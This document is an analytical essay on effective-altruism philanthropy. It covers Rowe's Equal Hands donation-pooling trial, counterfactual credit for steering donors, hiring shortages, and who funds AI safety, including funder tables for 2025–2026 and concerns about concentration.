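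The announcement illustrated this with three donors:

- A pledges $500 and votes for half to go to GCRs and half to animal welfare.
- B pledges $50 and votes for all of it to go to GCRs.
- C pledges $100 and votes for all of it to go to global health.

The total is $650. Averaging the three votes gives 50% to GCRs, 33.3% to global health and 16.7% to animal welfare.

| | Donors' own choices | Equal votes |
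|---|---|---|
| GCRs | $300 | $325 |
| Global health | $100 | $216.67 |
| Animal welfare | $250 | $108.33 |

B and C can still give all their money to the causes they voted for. A makes up the difference, giving $275 to GCRs, $116.67 to global health and $108.33 to animal welfare. Each vote directs a third of the total, or $216.67. B therefore gains $166.67 of influence and C gains $116.67, while A loses $283.33. In general, a donor's gain or loss is the average pledge minus their own.

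Someone who cares only about their favourite cause therefore does best by pledging the minimum and giving the rest directly. Rowe acknowledged that the donors who could give the most had the least reason to join. Those who gave more than the average would have to value other people's judgement as a hedge against their own mistakes, or want to support a more democratic way of giving.

### The first two months

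In October 2024, 20 donors pledged $4,430. Two of them failed to pay, leaving a gap of $75 for backers to fill. In the update that followed in December, Rowe reported that 22 people had taken part over two months and given $7,495.01:

| | Amount given | Change from donors' own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | $3,133.35 | −$1,662.15 |
| GCRs | $2,093.91 | +$1,520.16 |
| Global health | $1,694.85 | −$54.15 |
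| EA community building | $319.38 | +$179.63 |
| Climate change | $253.52 | +$16.52 |

GCRs received more than three and a half times the $573.75 they would have received if donors had divided their own money as they voted. Supporters of animal welfare tended to make the largest pledges, while supporters of GCRs were more likely to sign up, especially at the $25 minimum. Rowe did not know why. If supporters of GCRs had noticed the incentive, it would have produced this pattern, and Rowe thought they might be more inclined to reason that way. But the pattern would also appear if there were more of them and they had less to give.

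Rowe called the comparison a "pseudo-counterfactual". It assumes that people would otherwise have donated the same amounts in the proportions they voted for, and it excludes what they gave outside the scheme. The GCR category also included biosecurity and other risks, so the totals do not measure how much went to AI safety.

The trial took only about 45 minutes of Rowe's time each month, but it stayed small. By 7 December, 12 donors had pledged $2,915 for the third month, and supporters of GCR work were dropping out faster than others. The trial should have ended in spring 2025. No six-month results appear among Rowe's EA Forum posts up to November 2025, and there is no sign that the scheme became the permanent, member-governed fund that Rowe had considered.

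Requiring every voter to donate probably kept numbers down. Tremlett (2025) reports in *Donation Election 2025 Winners* that 314 people voted in the Forum's own donation election a year later, but only 44 donated. The three winning charities shared about $15,200. Rowe had set a minimum donation to discourage spam votes, and had asked people to vote on causes because votes on charities tend to reward good publicity. His worry about publicity was reasonable. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, a review of another community funding trial, one evaluator complained that people who donated to their own projects had destroyed the information that made the exercise worthwhile.

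### Votes and expertise

Larks, a Forum commenter, welcomed the experiment but thought the case for it was weak. The announcement had described a technology founder who gives $1 million a year to animal welfare, and a charity worker who gives $100 to global health because they have come to doubt that animal charities do much good. Equal votes were supposed to let the worker's knowledge influence how the founder's money was spent. Larks replied that the worker could write to the founder, or the founder could hire the worker as an adviser. Either would give someone with rare knowledge a great deal of influence, whereas a vote gives them no more than anyone else. Larks also objected to Rowe's claim that wealth was unlikely to correlate with more accurate views about the world, arguing that EA's major donors had mostly succeeded in business or investment, which reward good judgement.

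Rowe answered from memory of about 15 donors in or near EA who had given over $1 million. Roughly 33% (about five people) had inherited money or a family business. About 40% (six) had mostly earned it, counting some who had made early bets on cryptocurrency, and 20% (three) had worked hard but also been extremely lucky. Rowe was unsure about the rest, about one person. These few cases weaken the idea that donors' fortunes prove their judgement, but they are not evidence that a group of volunteers would choose better. Rowe's impression was that the best-informed people were often mid-level employees, who have wide networks and hear fewer flattering distortions than people with power.

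A commenter, Jason, defended equal votes without denying that wealth might go with better judgement. He doubted that someone earning $250,000 deserved five times the weight of someone earning $50,000, but argued that even if they did, each further fivefold rise in income should add much less. The richest donors already decide where most of the money goes, so someone who controls a small part of it and wants a better balance can reasonably give everyone an equal say over that part.

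Larks's point about experts remains, since Equal Hands could not give more weight to people who knew more. Julia Wise, who has long pooled donations with her husband, Kaufman, said she was happy to share decisions with people whose strengths and weaknesses she knew, but much less keen to do so with strangers. Rowe had set up an online channel where participants could explain their votes, which would at least have let them learn something about one another's reasoning.

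## Where an extra dollar does most good, and what this means for AI safety

Equal Hands moved money from animal welfare towards global catastrophic risks, but whether that did any good depends on what the money would have achieved for animals. In *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* (2025), Rowe discussed this kind of comparison for people who influence others' giving, such as charity evaluators and donor advisers. Rowe argued that they should take credit only for the improvement over the counterfactual, meaning what the donor would otherwise have done with the money.

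### Credit for the difference

On this view, the value of influencing a donor is the amount of money moved multiplied by how much more good each dollar does in its new use. Suppose an adviser persuades a large EA donor to move $1 million from a project that yields 95 units of value per dollar to one that yields 105. That adds 10 million units. Persuading a conventional foundation to move $1 million from a useless project to one that yields 10 units per dollar adds the same amount, even though the foundation's new grant is less than a tenth as cost-effective as the EA donor's. Rowe thought people in EA would celebrate the first change and overlook the second.

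Rowe was thinking of a real case, in which a New York community foundation that mostly supports culture and the arts had paid for a programme on urban wild animals. Forum readers asked whether this was a good use of money, since far more wild animals live outside cities. Rowe, who disclosed a complicated conflict of interest, thought it more useful to ask what else a foundation that could only fund work in New York would have chosen. If the alternative was community gardens, even a mildly useful animal programme was a big improvement.

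The same reasoning reduces the credit that charities can claim. Large EA funders are often thoughtful, so a funder that had not backed a particular project would probably have backed another good one. The project's contribution is how much better it is than that alternative. Rowe had already judged a decade of personal giving this way, and counted only around $30,000 of the about $90,000 donated or set aside as counterfactually good.

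Rowe also concluded that charity evaluators probably do most of their good by bringing in new donors, and that perfectly accurate rankings matter less. Stien, who works at Animal Charity Evaluators, replied that the organization tries to do both. She gave the example of encouraging conservation funders to consider wild animal welfare, and said many conventional funders wanted help to do more within their own fields.

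### When donors won't move

Caroline Mills, who had spent a decade in fundraising, was less hopeful. She agreed there were more chances to improve conventional giving, but said few attempts succeed. Philanthropists choose causes for personal reasons that outsiders can rarely influence, and winning over a new donor can take years. Rowe strongly agreed that this is difficult and described EA donors as unusually willing to change their minds.

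Her point adds a term to the sum, because the gain has to be multiplied by the chance that the donor agrees. The chances in this table are invented, but they show how much the answer can change:

| Donor and proposed change | Chance the donor agrees | Average gain per dollar | Expected gain from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA donor, from 95 to 105 units | 50% | 10 | 5 million |
| Conventional foundation, from 0 to 10 units | 5% | 10 | 0.5 million |
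| EA donor, from 95 to 105 units, with an adviser who is right 60% of the time | 50% | 2 | 1 million |
| EA donor, from 100 to 1,000 units in another cause | 2% | 900 | 18 million |

Given these chances, the adviser would need a conventional foundation with $10 million to match the EA donor's $1 million. That is conceivable, since most philanthropic money is outside EA.

The third row reflects a point by another commenter, Sam Roth, that someone who advises donors already close to the best options can easily move money in the wrong direction. If the adviser is right 60% of the time and does equal damage the other 40%, the average gain drops from 10 units to 2. Rowe had not considered this but thought it seemed right.

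The last row is the most serious problem for Rowe's argument. Rowe acknowledged that even the best opportunities may differ enormously in value, and thought causes probably differ by many orders of magnitude. If so, a small chance of moving a donor from one good cause to another could be worth more than any realistic improvement to conventional giving. David Reinstein said he had often heard this reply when he urged GiveWell to rate mainstream charities. He answered that nobody had solid evidence that those charities were so far behind.

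Rowe had seen no formal comparison of how hard the two kinds of donor are to influence, so the post's method of calculation is better supported than its result. Rowe also thought it was a fairly strong objection that talented people could do something better than run a mildly useful programme. For that reason, Rowe applied the argument mainly to advisers and evaluators, whose work is to inform other people's decisions.

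### Where Rowe sees gaps

In the 2024 reflections, Rowe felt best about large gifts to brand-new projects, which had probably sped those projects up a lot. Rowe now saw a 10% chance that the best animal welfare interventions were those for farmed vertebrates, such as chickens and pigs, down from 95% in 2014.

Part of the reason was that Open Philanthropy and donors outside EA could fund essentially all the good opportunities for farmed vertebrates, as Rowe explained in September 2024. Rowe also expected the best of these, corporate campaigns, to keep getting less cost-effective. Rowe therefore thought EA donors should give mostly to work on invertebrates and wild animals. For example, Rowe thought two to five years of research might produce a great way to reduce the suffering that insecticides cause, and that funders should have prioritised this research earlier. Rowe had helped to found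 organisations in both fields and so had an interest in this ranking, though it does follow from the argument about what other donors would fund.

These gaps could not absorb unlimited money. In another 2024 discussion, Rowe strongly agreed that it would be better to spend an extra $100 million on animal welfare than on global health if animal groups had several years to prepare, but strongly disagreed if they had to spend it within two years.

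*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) has since reported that GiveWell lowered its funding threshold from eight times its benchmark to six, and that Coefficient lowered its own from 2,000 times to 1,000. A marginal grant now has to do only three-quarters as much good as before at GiveWell, and half as much at Coefficient. Rowe has not commented on this, but it strengthens the case for moving a global health donor to something that large funders neglect, at least while the extra money lasts. Coefficient has said that the $1 billion gift may be a one-off.

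### A thousand applicants and nobody to hire

Rowe's advice that most people should earn to give assumed that EA had enough applicants for most jobs. *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful* (2025) complicates that assumption. By then Rowe had helped run several dozen hiring rounds for around 15 organisations. Hundreds or thousands of people applied for each role, yet employers were often unhappy with their options. Searches for leaders and recruiters consistently failed to find strong candidates.

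Rowe believed a few people perform far better than everyone else, and that hiring tests can screen out weak candidates but can't reliably identify exceptional ones. Rowe wanted organisations to check whether their tests had predicted performance and to find out how rejected candidates did elsewhere, which few attempt.

An organisation may look short of talent partly because its funding is too short-term. Jason Green-Lowe, who had led the Center for AI Policy, commented that an organisation with six months of funding and one or two jobs to fill can't justify spending dozens of hours on improving its hiring.

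Rowe suspected that AI organisations had an advantage over animal charities because AI risk was more fashionable and attracted far more applicants. In theory, that should mean better candidates, but Rowe gave no figures, and more applicants also means more applications to read. Rowe said recruiters need to know, for example, that someone who worked on Anthropic's safety policy has a very different background from someone who worked at Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. But Rowe wasn't sure that employers were wise to rely on such clues.

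### What Rowe has said about AI safety

Rowe has not published a piece specifically about how to fund AI safety, and none of the 27 posts listed on Rowe's Forum profile from January 2019 to November 2025 is about it. Rowe's views on the subject appear only in remarks made while discussing other things. Rowe had a professional interest in it as director of operations at GovAI, which received $2,995,207 from Open Philanthropy in February 2025.

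Rowe's most substantial remark came in July 2025, in a discussion of expected value, which is the average of an action's possible results weighted by their probability. Rowe described an action with ten equally likely outcomes, of which six make the world worse by one unit, three change nothing and one makes it better by seven. The expected value is positive, at 0.1, but there is a 60% chance of doing harm. Rowe imagined that a lot of AI risk work could be like this. A research project might be likely to do slight harm by advancing AI capabilities and have a very small chance of greatly reducing the danger, so that its average effect would be good even though its median effect was harmful.

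Brad West replied that such gambles make sense when many people take them independently, because the occasional large success makes up for the failures. By Rowe's numbers, 100 independent projects of this kind would still have about a one-in-three chance of doing more harm than good in total, and 1,000 would have about a 9% chance. Another commenter, Jason, doubted that EA projects were independent, since many need approval from the same few funders. Rowe did not make the connection, but this is another reason to want more funders in AI safety, because a mistake by one dominant funder can make many projects fail together.

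Rowe thought the EA movement's shift towards catastrophic risks made the movement more likely to end up neutral or harmful, even if the shift was good in expectation. In 2024, Rowe listed ways EA might turn out badly. One was that AI risk is overblown and slowing AI does harm. Another was that most of the danger comes from problems such as algorithmic bias, and that conflict between AI safety advocates and people working on those problems makes them harder to solve. Rowe considered none of these especially likely, and was not arguing against AI safety work or rejecting expected value.

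In the November 2025 post on counterfactuals, Rowe suggested that advising Anthropic donors might achieve less than advising people with no interest in cost-effectiveness, because many Anthropic donors would give well anyway. Rowe allowed that Anthropic donors might also be much easier to influence. In a later Forum comment, it seemed to Rowe that funders of EA community building had concentrated so heavily on placing people in careers that projects such as a writing programme had struggled to start. That comment was about EA in general, but it could apply to AI safety groups that depend on the same funders.

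### Who pays for AI safety now

When Rowe wrote about earning to give in 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund was hundreds of thousands of dollars a month short. The sums are now much larger. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders:

| | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
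| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation, based in the UK and Sweden | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient's share drops from about 72% to 54%. Both figures are approximate because some money is counted twice, Macroscopic's total includes other causes, and several of the 2026 amounts are targets. But the share moved in the direction Rowe had wanted, even as Coefficient more than doubled its own giving.

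There are fewer independent donors than funders. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplies most of Coefficient's money, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and about $5 million for a new grantmaking platform, Lightcone Commons. Including those contributions, nearly 56% of funding comes through Coefficient or from Moskovitz. Rowe's ideal is for a single organisation to get no more than 40% of its funding from one source. For the whole field to meet that standard, other funders would have to give about $730 million more.

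Some organisations have found several backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) named Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others as the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Relying on five funders is safer than relying on one if they give similar amounts, but much less so if one provides most of the money.

A sudden withdrawal would also do more damage now. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* put the FTX Future Fund's total awards at $150 million to $200 million. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported that Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. Recent grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity.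 Multi-year grants give organisations time to look for other funders, as Wild Animal Initiative did, but few funders could replace sums this large.

Much more may come from AI companies. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and Fortune reported that its seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If each owns about 1.8% of the company, those pledges were worth around $38 billion at its February valuation of $380 billion. That would cover about 20 years of spending at the level expected for 2026. But the pledges are not legally binding, the share price may fall and much of the money may go to other causes. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion this year across all its programmes, according to The Next Web (2026). As of 1 November it had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

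### Money, independence or people

Coefficient says that staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which advertised jobs at Coefficient, estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and that this money would usually sit unspent otherwise. Coefficient has reason to make its vacancies sound important, and by mid-October 2026 its careers page listed no open roles. Still, it turned a large budget into grants faster after it shortened its investigations and let one additional person approve a typical grant.

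This changes Rowe's calculation. Rowe noted that a project deserves more credit when its funder has more money than good opportunities, because the funder might otherwise have given nothing. By that reasoning, someone who starts a strong AI safety organisation, or finds one for Coefficient to fund, adds far more than someone who competes for a fixed budget. They don't deserve full credit, because unspent money can still do good later. How much the delay matters depends on how soon powerful AI arrives.

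The same facts lead to the opposite conclusion for a donor with $20,000. If Coefficient is ready to pay for the best-known AI safety groups, a gift to one of them mostly saves Coefficient money, much as Rowe thought gifts for farmed vertebrates did. Rowe has not made this comparison, and it has limits, since Coefficient expects to keep rejecting many good proposals. Before its September announcement, Coefficient had estimated that the AI safety opportunities it recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending in the field.

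Small new projects still seem to be short of money. In July 2026, Manifund's grantmaking.ai initiative divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants, though reviewers had endorsed 91. Funding the other 58 endorsed applicants at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8 million, or roughly 88 gifts of $20,000. Rowe's mid-sized donors could fill this kind of gap, although an endorsement doesn't prove that a project is worth funding.

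Mid-sized donors have few funds to give through. Coefficient is looking for donors who give more than $250,000 a year, Longview's private funds are open to those giving over $100,000, and Lightcone Commons asks for a real chance of distributing at least $50,000. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund are open to smaller donors, but together they expect to grant only about $12 million this year, less than 1% of the total. Mid-sized donors who want to give elsewhere have to choose organisations themselves, which involves the difficulties Neel Nanda described.

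Money from AI companies would reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz, but it would create a conflict of interest, because people whose wealth is in Anthropic or OpenAI shares may be reluctant to support groups that want to restrict those companies. Some existing funders have policies to avoid such conflicts. By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures give the Against Malaria Foundation any equity they acquire by investing in AI companies, so that they have no financial stake in the policies they fund. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

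If the new donors arrive, total funding will probably be a smaller problem for AI safety than finding people who can spend it well. Money that depends on neither Coefficient nor the AI companies will remain scarce, and the groups that criticise both need it most. If this inference from Rowe's general case is right, earning to give is more valuable in AI safety as a source of independent funding than as a way to raise the total.
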